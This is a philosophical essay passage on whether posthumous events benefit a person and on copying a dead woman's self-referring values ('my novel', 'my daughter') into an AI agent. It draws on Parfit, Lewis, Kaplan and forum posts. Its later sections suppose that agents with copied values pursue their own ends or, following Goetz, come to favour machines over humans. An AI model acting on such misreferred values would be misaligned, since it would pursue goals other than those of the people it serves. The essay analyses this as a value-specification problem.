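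Other philosophers think the harm happens after Zed's death, so they look for something that still exists then to suffer it. In the 1970s Feinberg suggested that a person's interests are the true subjects of harm and can outlast the person. He later withdrew the idea because it treated each interest as if it were a little person. Daniel Sperling proposed a "Human Subject" that always exists but isn't physical, and Christopher Frugé once argued that people carry on after death as abstract objects. It isn't clear how Zed could turn into such a thing, or how harming it would harm Zed if he couldn't. An abstract object also isn't conscious, so it doesn't seem able to fare well or badly. Belliotti considered the person's life, in the biographer's sense, which later events can plainly affect, but he concluded that making someone's biography worse isn't the same as harming the person. Ada's copy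 at least exists and does things, so it may be a more promising candidate than any of these, but that depends on whether benefits to the copy are benefits to her.

Harriet Baber, and more recently Frugé, reject the existence requirement. They hold that the burial is bad for Zed after his death even though nothing exists at that time for it to be bad for. On their view, a harm occurs at the time of the event the desire is about, not at the time of the desire, which leads to odd results even among the living. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new Dodgers fan who learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and hopes they won. They didn't, so on this view she was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball. Eden Lin avoids that result by dating the harm to whichever comes later, the desire or the event. But to respect the existence requirement, he adds that the subject must exist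 at that time, which rules out posthumous harm altogether.

The remaining option is that the burial harms Zed, but not at any time. Nagel thought that some of the good and bad things that happen to people have no date, even though people exist at particular times. It would be absurd to say this about every harm, because a headache is bad for someone while it lasts. Restricting the claim to harms that aren't felt doesn't help much, since ridicule behind the businessman's back seems bad for him when it occurs. Restricting it to posthumous harms makes the view consistent, but the restriction looks designed to avoid the problem.

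Placing the harm in Zed's lifetime seems the least problematic of the four options. It keeps the existence requirement without needing a ghostly stand-in, and although it dates the harm oddly, that is easier to accept than harm that befalls nobody. But it only explains when a frustrated desire is bad for someone, not which desires count, and Ada's desire is less like Zed's than it may appear.

### Is the river too remote from Ada?

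Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit found that implausible and suggested counting only desires about a person's own life.

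That restriction treats Zed and Ada differently. What happens to Zed's remains seems to be about Zed, whereas the river would be the same if Ada had never lived beside it. A philosopher could therefore accept that burying Zed harms him but deny that cleaning the river benefits Ada. Most of the debate about posthumous harm uses examples like cremation or reputation, so an argument that works for those may not apply to Ada.

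But it is hard to say what makes a desire count as being about one's own life. Lukas imagines that Parfit instead wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. Strictly speaking, this new desire is about Parfit's life, but anyone who thought the original desire irrelevant should think the same of this one. Ada could likewise reword her wish as a wish to have lived in a town whose river ends up clean, and it would be strange if the rewording made the filter benefit her. Douglas Portmore raises a related problem for defenders of posthumous harm. He argues that a plausible desire theory has to restrict which desires count, and that once it does, desires about what happens after death no longer count.

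Mark Overvold proposed a stricter rule. He found it hard to see how anything after a person's death could be in that person's interest, so he counted only desires for things that can be true at a given time only if the person exists then. This excludes Zed's cremation. It also excludes Ada's river, even while she is alive, because the water could be clean without her, and Mia's safety for the same reason. Of Ada's three main wishes, only finishing her own novel would count. This rule avoids posthumous harm, but it also excludes many ordinary benefits. Heathwood, in the earlier paper, gives the example of sports fans who care as much about their team's winning as about anything in their own lives. The team can win without them, but it seems wrong to say that its victory can't benefit them.

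A more promising way to separate Ada from Parfit is by what each did about the desire. Parfit felt sympathy during one conversation. Ada wrote a pamphlet, argued with the mill and worried about the river for years. James Griffin drew a similar contrast between wanting a stranger on a train to succeed and wanting his own children to prosper. Only the second was one of the central aims on which the success of his life depended. Under Boonin's similar principle, a frustrated desire counts as a harm only if its object is relevant to the person's life.

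*The Vulnerability of the Dead* (Scarre, 2013) discusses a case very close to Ada's, in which a woman devotes herself to saving Venice from the sea. Christopher Belshaw, a critic of posthumous harm, accepts that her desire may be realistic and lasting, and that she may make sacrifices for it, but he can't see how the survival of Venice centuries later could be good for her. Scarre answers that the city isn't remote from her if saving it was much of what she lived for, and that if it sinks a few years after her death, her life's work has failed. He adds that a woman who cared about almost nothing except Venice would have a rather limited life even if the city survived, so its survival could improve her well-being only so far.

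He also objects to the idea that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if the desire refers to that person. Aristotle presumably wanted his son Nicomachus to live happily after Aristotle died. He may have wanted this for Nicomachus's sake, without thinking of him as "my son", and many people would call that the purest kind of love. It would be perverse if a son's happiness could benefit a father who thinks mostly about the connection to himself but not one who simply loves his son. Such a rule would also exclude Ada's wish for Mia's safety.

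According to Scarre, Portmore also argues that any desire will change or fade given enough time, so fulfilling one after death should never count. Scarre doubts that all desires fade this way, and replies that many actual desires are robust enough for their fulfilment to matter. That reply seems fair for Ada, who wanted a clean river for most of her adult life, but it would be a poor defence of a wish she formed on her last afternoon.

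Lukas thinks that none of these distinctions holds up. He imagines that Parfit makes the stranger's cure a central aim, says some encouraging words to him, enrols in medical school and then dies. Years later the stranger remembers the words, cheers up, takes his medicine and recovers. Parfit's aim has succeeded, but someone who thought the original recovery irrelevant to Parfit will probably think the same of this one. Lukas concludes that both recoveries benefit Parfit. A person has perhaps millions or billions of desires over a lifetime, so fulfilling a mild wish about a stranger could bring a real benefit that is too small for anyone to notice in the total.

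People may well react differently from Lukas to the chicken-bone story, since it is somewhat tempting to say that Parfit did a good thing with his short life. But Ada doesn't need to settle that argument, because her desire counts whether all desires count or only important projects do. It fails to count only under the narrower restrictions, which are hard to square with the cases of parents and football fans.

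### Can anything benefit a person without changing the person?

Belshaw has a more basic objection, which applies to Zed as much as to Ada. He holds that a person is harmed only if their internal condition becomes worse than it was or than it would have been. A change in how they are related to other things isn't enough. When a man dies abroad, his wife immediately becomes a widow, though nothing in her body or mind has yet changed. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, and it can happen even to people who no longer exist. John Paul I went from being the last pope but one to the last but two when his successor, John Paul II, died and the cardinals elected someone else, but nobody would say this harmed him.

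Belshaw used the objection against Luper's example of a researcher who works hard to find a cure for lung cancer within ten years. Luper held that it is good for the researcher if someone finds the cure in that time, even if the researcher has died. Belshaw agreed that the researcher was interested in a cure but denied that one found after the researcher's death could be in the researcher's interests. He compared the case to a book that flops after its author's death. The author's experience would have been the same if the book had done well.

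Scarre reasonably complains that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because a defender of posthumous harm already denies that experience is all that matters. Belshaw's view also implies that the deceived businessman is perfectly well off, provided the deception never changes his body or mind. Someone who can accept that implication has a consistent position. For everyone else, the businessman is evidence that some relations matter to how a life goes, even if being the last pope but two isn't one of them.

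Lukas explains how this could be so by distinguishing a person from her life. An exact duplicate of Ada, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have the same body and mind but no river, daughter or mill, so her life would be different from Ada's. If well-being is about how good a life is for the person who lives it, then facts about what Ada wanted and whether it came true can belong to her life without being features of her body or mind. Lukas doesn't offer a complete account of what belongs to a life, and a sceptic could reply that events after death don't. A biographer of Ada would probably disagree and include the filter in the story of her life.

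Our judgements about particular lives don't all support the same answer. Scarre describes King Priam dying peacefully just before the Greek fleet arrives and destroys Troy and everyone he loves. It seems wrong to say that everything turned out all right for Priam. Scarre also invents a painter, Vin Gough, who wants the approval of the best critics but dies poor and convinced that he has failed. Galleries then start paying millions for his pictures, but it seems equally wrong to say that his life went well. Scarre suggests that we attend to the collapse of Priam's achievements but to Gough's misery, and both are part of well-being.

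An unrestricted desire theory can allow for this without treating the two cases as different in kind. Vin Gough's late success adds something to a life that also contained poverty, loneliness and daily disappointment, but one satisfied desire needn't outweigh those. He may also have wanted recognition while he could enjoy it, in which case the sales weren't quite what he wanted. Ada's case is simpler in this respect, because she wanted the river to be clean and wasn't seeking recognition.

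### Posthumous repugnancy

If small benefits and harms continue after death, they might add up. Kultgen uses this possibility to argue against posthumous harm. In the example, Rosa lives happily to a hundred and achieves every goal except one that she holds weakly, that people will say only good things about her after her death. Her neighbours, who think she was the Antichrist, found a cult whose members speak ill of her every day for thousands of years. If each insult frustrates her desire and harms her slightly, the total harm eventually outweighs all the good in her life, and her life turns out not to have been worth living.

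Dating the harm to Rosa's lifetime doesn't solve the problem. Her life would then become not worth living as soon as she formed the desire, even if that day felt pleasant to her. Kultgen finds this absurd. A man who has had a wonderful life and has two hours left can't reasonably fear that later insults will make it a bad one. It also wouldn't be reasonable for Rosa to die at thirty and give up seventy excellent years, even if that were the only way to prevent the slander. Since posthumous harm is already controversial, Kultgen thinks we should reject the idea rather than accept such results.

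One reply is that a desire can be frustrated only once, so only the cult's first insult does harm. Kultgen answers by comparing Michael and Dwight, who both want their partners to be faithful and never learn that they aren't. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's has a long affair with fifty infidelities. If people can be harmed without feeling it, Dwight is surely harmed more.

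Another reply is that no amount of posthumous harm can outweigh the good in a person's life. Kultgen objects that if any lifetime harm, however slight, is worse than endless posthumous harm, then posthumous harm is too trivial to care about. That fits badly with the original judgement that the businessman suffered a serious misfortune. A milder proposal is that repeated harms matter less and less, or stop adding up at some limit. Kultgen imagines a travelling salesperson who moves every three months for thirty years while an old enemy follows and spreads slander in each new town. The salesperson never finds out, and minds slander as much at the end as at the beginning. Kultgen sees no reason why a later slander should do less harm than an earlier one.

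Boonin weighs harms, felt or unfelt, by how strongly the person would want to avoid them, so an unfelt harm is twice as bad as a felt one if the person would want to avoid it twice as much. Kultgen replies that this is compatible with his argument, since thousands of small harms can still add up to a large one. That reply depends on weighing each insult separately, but we could instead ask how much Rosa would give up to avoid the whole history of the cult. Presumably she wouldn't give up much, because the desire was weak, and Kultgen himself says it would be unreasonable for her to give up seventy good years. Weighed as a whole, everything the cult ever says about her harms her less than those years benefit her.

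If this reply is right, two identical insults can add different amounts of harm, depending on how many came before. Kultgen thinks that would be very strange, but it seems fairly ordinary. Someone who hates gossip may care a great deal whether there are no rumours or one, and hardly at all whether there are ninety or ninety-one. Dwight can still be worse off than Michael, because he would presumably give up more to avoid a long affair than a single kiss.

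The same question arises for benefits. If every clean day on the river added a fixed amount to Ada's well-being, an agent that maintained the filter for ten thousand years could turn even a miserable life into a very good one. If her benefit depends instead on how much she cared about the river's whole future, it has a limit, and she probably cared far more about the first fifty years than about the last fifty.

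### What the clean river does for Ada

Suppose the agent has persuaded the mill to install the filter, and the water is clean. Except for those who think a desire and its object must exist at the same time, everyone can agree that Ada's value is satisfied. They disagree about whether this is good for her.

| Position | Is the clean river good for Ada? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, because she never experiences it |
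| Desire and object must overlap in time | No, because her desire ended when she died |
| Every desire counts (Lukas) | Yes, in proportion to how much she wanted it |
| Only desires about one's own life count (Parfit) | Probably not, because the river isn't about her |
| Only desires for things that require one's existence count (Overvold) | No, and it wouldn't have been if she were alive |
| Important projects count (Scarre) | Yes, because the river was a large part of her life |
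| Harm and benefit require an internal change (Belshaw) | No, because nothing in her body or mind changes |
| Posthumous harm and benefit have absurd results (Kultgen) | No |

Those who answer yes can still disagree about when Ada benefits. Most would say the filter was good for her during the years when she wanted it. Baber's view places the benefit after the filter was installed, when Ada no longer existed. On the remaining views, the benefit either has no date or goes to something that stands in for her.

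Someone who answers no may still think the agent ought to have acted. Heathwood notes that burying Zed could be wrong because it breaks a promise to him or violates his rights, even if it doesn't harm him. The people who promised Ada they would take care of the river might owe her the filter on the same grounds.

None of the answers in the table depends on whether the agent has a copy of Ada's values. The agent only made the river clean, which the town's treatment plant could also have done. If a stranger who had never heard of Ada had paid for the filter, each position's answer about whether that was good for her would be the same.

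The cause would matter if people benefit only when their own efforts succeed. The stranger's filter would then do nothing for Ada, while the agent's might, because she gave the interviews that led to it. But her efforts could succeed without a copy of her values, much as Parfit's did when the stranger he had encouraged remembered his words. For example, the mill's owner might find her pamphlet, feel ashamed and order the filter.

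## Do copied values still refer to the same people and things?

When the agent began cleaning the river, nobody had to ask which river Ada meant. Her novel is a harder case. She told the engineers, "I want to finish my novel." Suppose they copy that sentence accurately into the agent, and the agent comes to want what anyone who sincerely said it would want. The agent now wants to finish its own novel. It doesn't have one, so it may start one, while Ada's stays at chapter nine.

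Ada's wish about the novel is a self-directed (*de se*) value because its content involves "I" or "my". Her wish for Mia's safety is a named-object (*de re*) value because it is about one particular person, no matter who holds the wish. The wording doesn't always show which kind a wish is. Ada often said "my daughter" when she meant Mia. If an agent copied that wish and took "my" to mean the agent's own, the wish would refer to no one, because the agent has no daughter.

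### Perry's sugar and Kaplan's twins

The modern discussion of "I" owes a good deal to the opening example in John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail gets thicker with each lap. Finally he realises that the sack is in his own cart, and he stops to fix it.

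Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess." He argued that no other way of referring to himself explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. Similarly, if he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved and that he was in an A&P instead. The belief about the bearded philosopher would then be false, though he really was making a mess. Or he might have seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for someone else. He would then have believed that the man he saw, who was in fact John Perry, was making a mess, but he would have pushed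 his cart faster instead of stopping.

Perry's solution was to separate the state a believer is in from what the person believes by being in it. Every shopper ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, and we can expect each to look in their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. So people sometimes have to change state to keep believing the same thing. Someone who expects a meeting at noon has to move from "it will begin" to "it is beginning" to "it has begun". Rip Van Winkle slept for twenty years and woke in the same states, so he falsely believed, for example, that he was a young man. Engineers who copy Ada's sentence unchanged make a similar mistake about the person rather than the time.

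David Kaplan's *Demonstratives*, which circulated in typescript from 1977, distinguishes a sentence's character from its content, and both terms are still in use. Character is the standing rule that any competent speaker knows, such as that "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Content is what a particular speaker says with the sentence on a particular occasion. Kaplan represents a character as a function that takes a context and returns a content. For "I finish my novel", the function returns the proposition that Ada finishes Ada's novel when Ada is speaking, and the proposition that the agent finishes the agent's novel when the agent is speaking. Because the speaker has changed, the engineers can keep either the function or the proposition it returned for Ada, but not both.

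Making the copy more accurate wouldn't ensure that its values refer to the same people and things. Kaplan imagines raising identical twins, Castor and Pollux, in exactly the same conditions and adjusting their brains whenever they begin to differ. Each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." Pollux was born first, so only Castor is right, even though nothing in their heads differs. Kaplan concluded that two people in the same cognitive state will almost inevitably disagree about something.

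Kaplan uses Perry's example of a bear attack to show whether character or content matters for action. If Ada and a friend each think "a bear is about to attack me", both will roll into a ball and keep still. If both think that the bear is about to attack Ada, she will roll into a ball and the friend will run for help. So two agents whose thoughts have the same character behave alike, while two agents whose thoughts have the same content may need to behave differently. For most of what Ada wanted, the engineers should try to build a system that is like the friend who runs for help, keeping the content of her values even when that means behaving differently from her.

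Philosophers disagree about whether "I" has a special part in explaining why people act. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes Cappelen and Dever, who set out in 2013 to show that "the entire topic is an illusion", and calls Perry's answer to them devastating. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintained that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally meant. The dispute matters little for copying, because "my novel" picks out different books for different speakers either way, and that is enough to set Ada's agent to work on the wrong one.

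### Pairs of a world and a person

A common way to describe a desire precisely is as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is satisfied. Ada's desire for a clean river would be the set of all worlds in which the river is clean. Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that a set of worlds can't capture every desire.

David Lewis imagined two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and so know every ordinary fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They like their world just as it is, and neither minds which god he turns out to be. If one of them came to want to be the god with the manna, he would want something more than before, but it could not be a further fact about the world, since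 he already wants all of those.

Lewis's remedy was to let a desire pick out individuals as well as worlds. One way is to use pairs (*w*, *i*), where *w* is a world and *i* is the individual in it that the desire treats as "me". Lewis credits the philosopher W. V. Quine with a very similar idea, worked out for a cat that wants to get onto a roof, away from a dog. Suppose a world contains two similar cats, one on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. The cat wants that world with the cat on the roof as "me" and fears the same world with the other cat as "me", so the world alone can't be what it wants or fears.

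Ada's wishes about the river and the novel then look like this:

- River: all pairs (*w*, *i*) such that the river is clean in *w*.
- Novel: all pairs (*w*, *i*) such that *i* finishes *i*'s novel in *w*.

Suppose that in one world the agent finishes a novel of its own and Ada's stops at chapter nine. That world belongs to the novel set when paired with the agent, but not when paired with Ada. With the river, the choice of person makes no difference, because *i* plays no part in deciding which pairs belong. So the engineers can safely copy a wish word for word if, for every world that matters, pairing it with Ada and pairing it with the agent give the same answer.

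Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, gives an example in which two people have the same self-directed desire but only one gets what he wants. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards. Each learns that he is one of the two, that E will probably recover smoothly, and that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each wants not to be D, and only E's desire is satisfied.

Lewis would say that the amnesiacs have the same desire, and that Ada and a word-for-word copy do too. He discusses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis holds that Heimson believes about himself just what Hume believed about himself, except that Hume was right. In Perry's terms, they are in the same state but believe different things. Lewis thought both descriptions workable and preferred his own because it was simpler. Whether or not the agent's desire counts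 as the same as Ada's, it can be satisfied while hers isn't.

### Desires that leave the self out

Lewis went further and treated every desire as self-directed. On his account, wanting the river to be clean is wanting to be someone who lives in a world where it is clean. He noted that this makes a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, rather like a snob who wants to live in a better part of town. Both want a nice location, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space.

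Nolan objects that many ordinary desires are about worlds the person isn't in. He would much rather his parents had stayed together happily and never had children than been kidnapped and tortured to death six months before his conception. He doesn't exist in either case, so if he only wanted to live in a world where his parents do well, he would have no preference between the two cases. People can also want the Axis to have lost the Second World War even if they themselves would then never have existed. Nolan calls a wish not to be in the same world as suffering "cosmic squeamishness", and distinguishes it from wanting there to be no suffering.

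Lewis could reply that the difference between minding poverty and minding sharing a world with it rarely affects what anyone does, since people making decisions already exist. Nolan grants much of this but thinks the difference affects what people regret, how they react to imagined histories, and perhaps what they choose. Someone who minds sharing a world with poverty seems more likely to accept a way never to meet the poor than someone who minds poverty itself.

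Lewis's version is less of a problem for copying than it sounds, because Ada and her agent live in the same world, so a wish to live in a world where the river is clean has the same result for both of them. His version and Nolan's differ over worlds where the agent doesn't exist. An agent that wants what Ada wanted, in Nolan's sense, could wish that the engineers had never built it and had spent the money on a filter, while one that wants only to live in a world with a clean river has no view about such worlds. A narrower wish, to live *beside* a clean river, would be quite unsafe to copy, because the agent could satisfy it by moving to another town.

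### Two ways to copy Ada's wishes

The engineers can copy Ada's wording, or they can replace "I" and "my" with "Ada" and "Ada's". If they also replace the "I" in "I want", then "I want the river to be clean" becomes "Ada wants the river to be clean", which is only a fact about Ada. Believing that fact gives an agent a record of what Ada wants, or the instructions an executor needs, but it doesn't make the agent want a clean river. To make an adopter, the engineers have to keep the "I" in "I want" and replace only the first-person words that come after it.

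| What Ada said she wanted | If they copy the wording, the agent wants | If they put in Ada's name, the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| "the river to be clean" | The same river to be clean | The same river to be clean |
| "my daughter to be safe" | Its own daughter, if it ever has one, to be safe | Mia to be safe |
| "to finish my novel" | To finish a novel of its own | Ada to finish Ada's novel |

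In the first row, the copied value still refers to the right river only because Ada didn't say "the river in my town". If she had, an agent running in a data centre fifty miles away might have looked after the wrong one. In the second row, the copied value would also have kept the right reference if she had said "Mia".

Replacing "I" with Ada's name keeps the right book but changes the agent's relation to it. While Ada was alive, her wish to finish the novel gave her a reason to sit down and write. An agent that wanted Ada to finish it would have had reasons to take Mia to school, answer Ada's phone, and ask tactfully about chapter nine. It would have cared about Ada as a devoted friend does. Lewis compares this kind of description to a map without a "you are here" dot, which is incomplete but doesn't misrepresent the countryside. Ada's values, written with her name, describe her wishes accurately,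 but whoever reads them has to work out separately that they aren't Ada.

The wish in the bottom right of the table can't be fulfilled now that Ada is dead, because she can't finish anything. Her wish mentions her twice, once as the person who finishes the novel and once as its owner. The engineers could replace only the second mention, so that the agent wants to finish Ada's novel itself. It could do that, but it would be disappointed if Mia finished the novel first. Or they could drop the first mention, so that the agent wants someone to finish Ada's novel and is happy for Mia to do it. Both wishes are achievable, but neither is quite what Ada asked for. If she mainly wanted the book to exist, the change may not matter much. If she wanted to be a person who finishes things, rewording the wish can't give her that now, unless the agent somehow is Ada and its "I" therefore refers to her.

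### The same words in two heads

Comparing a copy of someone's values with the original line by line isn't enough to check it, because the same words can refer to different things. Armstrong (2017) gives an example in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a paper on how agents should act when they can't tell which of several copies they are. Two nationalists who live in different countries can both believe "my country right or wrong", yet they may end up on opposite sides of a war. If each replaced "my country" with the country's name, their disagreement would be clear from the wording.

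Armstrong considers perfect copies of a single person. If each copy's preference is "everything to me!", the copies are identical but disagree about which outcomes are better, since each wants the gains for herself. Copies devoted to an impersonal cause, such as making paperclips, don't disagree in this way. Similarly, a hundred agents with copies of Ada's wish for a clean river would be allies, but if each had a word-for-word copy of a wish to be the town's best novelist, they would be rivals, and at most one could get what it wanted.

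In the forum post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai explores why people have values in this awkward form by asking how someone could design a selfish agent. One design defines the agent's goal in terms of its own perceptions. Another writes a detailed description of the agent into its goal when it is created. In a third, the agent starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anybody who hasn't made the same observation. Wei Dai points out that humans can't start with a written description, because no baby is born with a detailed description of itself in its brain.

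In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov suggested that a brain can point to things instead of describing them. He compared this to a file offset, a number stored in a computer's memory that gives a position in a file, such as "start reading at byte 5,000". The number is useful because it is on the same computer as the file. If someone copies it to a computer with different files, it leads to different data, but moving the whole computer to another room doesn't change what it leads to.

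Ada's "my" works like the offset. In her head, it pointed to a particular manuscript, child and body without containing any information about them. The engineers copied "my" without the rest of her mind, which is like copying the offset without the disk. Copying her whole mind, including her memories, would be more like moving the computer to another room, except that the original would also stay where it was.

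### An egoist about to be copied

Wei Dai uses an example to show that self-directed values cause trouble even by their own standards. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then have to choose between two options. Option A gives 1 unit of pleasure to the copy that is choosing, and option B gives 2 units to the other copy.

Before the copying, the egoist prefers B. If they expect to wake up as either copy with equal probability, A is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 units and B is worth ½ × 2 = 1. If they count both copies fully as their future self, B is still better, at 2 units to A's 1. But the copy that later has to choose is also an egoist, and knows which copy it is. To this copy, A is worth 1 and B is worth nothing, so it chooses A, and would do so even if B gave the other copy 2,000.

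If the egoist has probability *p* of waking up as the chooser, A is worth *p* and B is worth 2(1 − *p*). B is therefore better whenever *p* is below two thirds, so the exact probability matters little. But the example does require an egoist who expects to be at least one of the copies. Someone who thought of both as strangers would have no selfish reason to prefer either option.

Wei Dai concludes that the egoist would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying starts. One way would be to replace "me" with a description that fits both copies, such as "anyone who remembers standing in this room". An agent with that goal takes B. So an egoist can have a selfish reason not to want their egoism copied faithfully.

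Something similar holds for Ada while she is alive to correct the file. A word-for-word copy would be more like her, but it would write its own novel. By her own values, she should prefer a less exact copy that wants her novel finished. Wei Dai is more hesitant about whether people in general should fix their values in this way. A person whose values have gradually narrowed might decide the narrowing was a mistake and want to undo it. Someone who undid all of it would no longer be selfish.

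### When humans care about humans

Phil Goetz's forum post *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises the same difficulty for the whole species. Goetz asks what happens when people copy their values into a machine and those values refer to the people who hold them. Suppose the machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It will learn that when people worry about suffering, poverty or homelessness, they nearly always mean the human kind. Goetz distinguishes three ways of reading this.

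| How the machine reads "humans care about humans" | What it cares about if it adopts the value |
|---|---|
| Each person cares about humans in particular (*de re*) | Humans |
| Each person cares about whatever meets some condition, which humans happen to meet (*de dicto*) | Whatever meets the condition, possibly including machines |
| Each person cares about "us" (*de se*) | Machines |

Goetz thinks the self-directed reading is the most likely. If people cared about humans in particular, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they had picked their own species out of all those on Earth. If they cared about whatever met some condition, it would be odd for so many different concerns, each with its own condition, to keep picking out humans. The self-directed reading needs no coincidence, and Goetz adds that evolutionary theory requires this reading.

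The argument from coincidence is a good one when the people observed differ. If the Smiths look after the Smiths and the Joneses look after the Joneses, anyone who denies that "my family" has something to do with it needs a separate explanation for every household. But everyone the machine has watched is human, so "humans" and "our own kind" fit its observations equally well. As with the sensible and perverse accounts of Ada signing the petition, watching more people of the same sort can't show which is right.

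Goetz therefore has to rely on which reading was more probable to begin with, and that depends on how people come to care about things. People become attached to those who feed them, talk to them and live next door, and these are almost always human. If attachment works like that, caring about particular humans is no coincidence. The reading on which people care about humans in particular would predict the right answer only one time in a million if each person had picked a species at random from a list of a million.

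The appeal to evolution also seems weaker than Goetz suggests. Natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives much better than it explains why they would favour a species of eight billion. And even if we can fully explain where a desire came from, its origin needn't be part of what the person wants. Ada probably came to love Mia because Mia was her daughter. If the hospital then told her that it had swapped Mia with another baby, she might well want to meet the other child, but she would hardly stop caring whether Mia was safe. A commenter on Goetz's post makes the same point with the example of a gay man who thinks his attraction to men is irrational because it won't lead to children. That belief won't make him want to date women. The commenter also asks why machines couldn't value humans as much as people value their own children.

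So the self-directed reading is probably right about much of people's loyalty to family and country, but Goetz hasn't shown that it is the most likely explanation for why people care about humanity. Very likely, people differ and some hold all three attitudes at once.

What a machine does with whichever reading is true is a further question. Another reply to Goetz denies that this is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. That seems right for machines designed like the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. The robot learns that a person wants coffee and tries to get coffee for that person, because its designers settled who the "I" is before the learning started. The worry is more serious for a machine that learns by imitating people, since imitation copies the wording.

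Goetz also objects to the obvious repair of replacing "us" with "humans". A person's concerns support each other because so many of them rest on the thought that these people are *us*. If a bare name replaces "us" in each concern, the machine has many separate concerns with no reason behind them, which Goetz fears could make it rigid, even fanatical. The worry about rigidity has some merit. Ada wanted to finish the novel because it was hers. If a letter showed that an old friend had written most of it and Ada had forgotten copying it out, she might well have given it up. An agent whose value simply points to that manuscript would carry on. But people don't usually become fanatical about a concern because they have no further reason for it. Most parents couldn't justify preferring their own child to the one next door, yet they can still be flexible about rules such as bedtime.

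### Values that call for their own adoption

In all these cases, the problem is that the agent takes over a value that was meant for someone else. Other values are partly about other people holding them. Suppose Ada belonged to a small chapel and wanted its faith to outlast her. She wanted there to be people who believed, so a building and hymn books wouldn't be enough.

Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) argues that much of what we do depends on expecting that other people will live after us. In an interview (Central Florida Public Media, *A Philosopher's Afterlife*, 2013), he suggests that cancer researchers would quite likely come to see their work as pointless if they learned that the world would end shortly after their own deaths, even though they would live just as long as before. He thinks we take for granted that our activities belong to a continuing chain of lives and generations.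 Altshuler's *The Significance of Future Generations* takes the argument to show that later generations matter to us and that our present values depend on our confidence that they will exist.

The researcher's case doesn't yet involve wanting others to adopt one's values. A cure needs patients, but it would work on patients who had never thought about cancer research. Traditions come closer to involving this. According to a handout on Scheffler from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), he sees taking part in a tradition as a way to preserve what one values beyond a single lifetime, and thinks it lets people see themselves as "custodians" of those values. The handout also reports his view that if we have this kind of connection to the future, the world after our death is more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers.

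Ada might have felt this way about the river as well, wanting it to be clean and also wanting the town to go on caring about it. Either wish could be satisfied without the other. A forgotten filter could keep the river clean after the town had stopped caring about it, or the town could go on caring while the river stayed filthy.

An adopter can do something for Ada, if her wish is of that second kind, just by adopting. If she wished for someone to hold the chapel's faith, and an agent really came to hold it, that alone would satisfy her wish. A record of the chapel's beliefs isn't a believer, and neither is an executor that pays the heating bill and plays recorded hymns on Sundays, though the executor might help to produce believers by hiring a good preacher.

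"I want others to believe" doesn't specify who the others are, so the engineers would have needed to ask Ada whom she would count. Some believers want people to come to the faith freely, and might not accept a convert that an engineer had produced by copying a file. Others would say that a child raised in the chapel hadn't had much choice either. If Ada hoped for a full chapel, she might count ten thousand copies of one file as one new member, or as none.

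Ada's wording raises a smaller puzzle. She would probably have said "I want my chapel to go on", and when the agent says this, "my" refers to the agent instead of Ada. But "my chapel" means the same chapel for everyone who belongs to it, just as "my country" means the same country for two nationalists who share one. If the congregation accepts the agent as a member, the agent can keep Ada's sentence word for word and still mean her chapel.

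## Does the agent that holds the copy take the original person's place?

If the agent that adopted Ada's values were Ada, its "I" would refer to her, and the engineers could have copied her sentences word for word. But an agent can take someone's place without being that person. It might give Ada what she had reason to want from staying alive, which philosophers call what matters in survival. Or it might fill her role for other people, as a new vicar does when the old one dies. The new vicar may do the job perfectly, but nobody would say that the old one survives because he has a successor.

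The word "same" can mean qualitatively identical (exactly alike) or numerically identical (one and the same thing), and the two are easy to confuse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the example of two white billiard balls, which are exactly alike but are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Whether the agent is Ada is a question of numerical identity, so being like her doesn't settle it.

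### The teletransporter

In Parfit's best-known case, a traveller enters a booth on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a radio signal carries the information to Mars. A machine there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button, and he has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast journey, while others think he has died and a replica has replaced him.

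In the Branch-Line Case, set some years later, the traveller presses the button again and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that the traveller can soon talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then the traveller learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica tries to console him. The replica loves the traveller's wife, will help to bring up the children, and will finish the book the traveller is writing, since he has all the drafts and intentions. The traveller admits that the replica can finish it as well as he could, and this consoles him a little.

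While both men are alive, they are clearly two people. If one pinches himself, the other feels nothing. This also makes it harder to believe that the first replica was the traveller, because the machine on Mars did the same thing both times. Ada's copy raised a similar doubt, because the engineers could have made it while she was alive.

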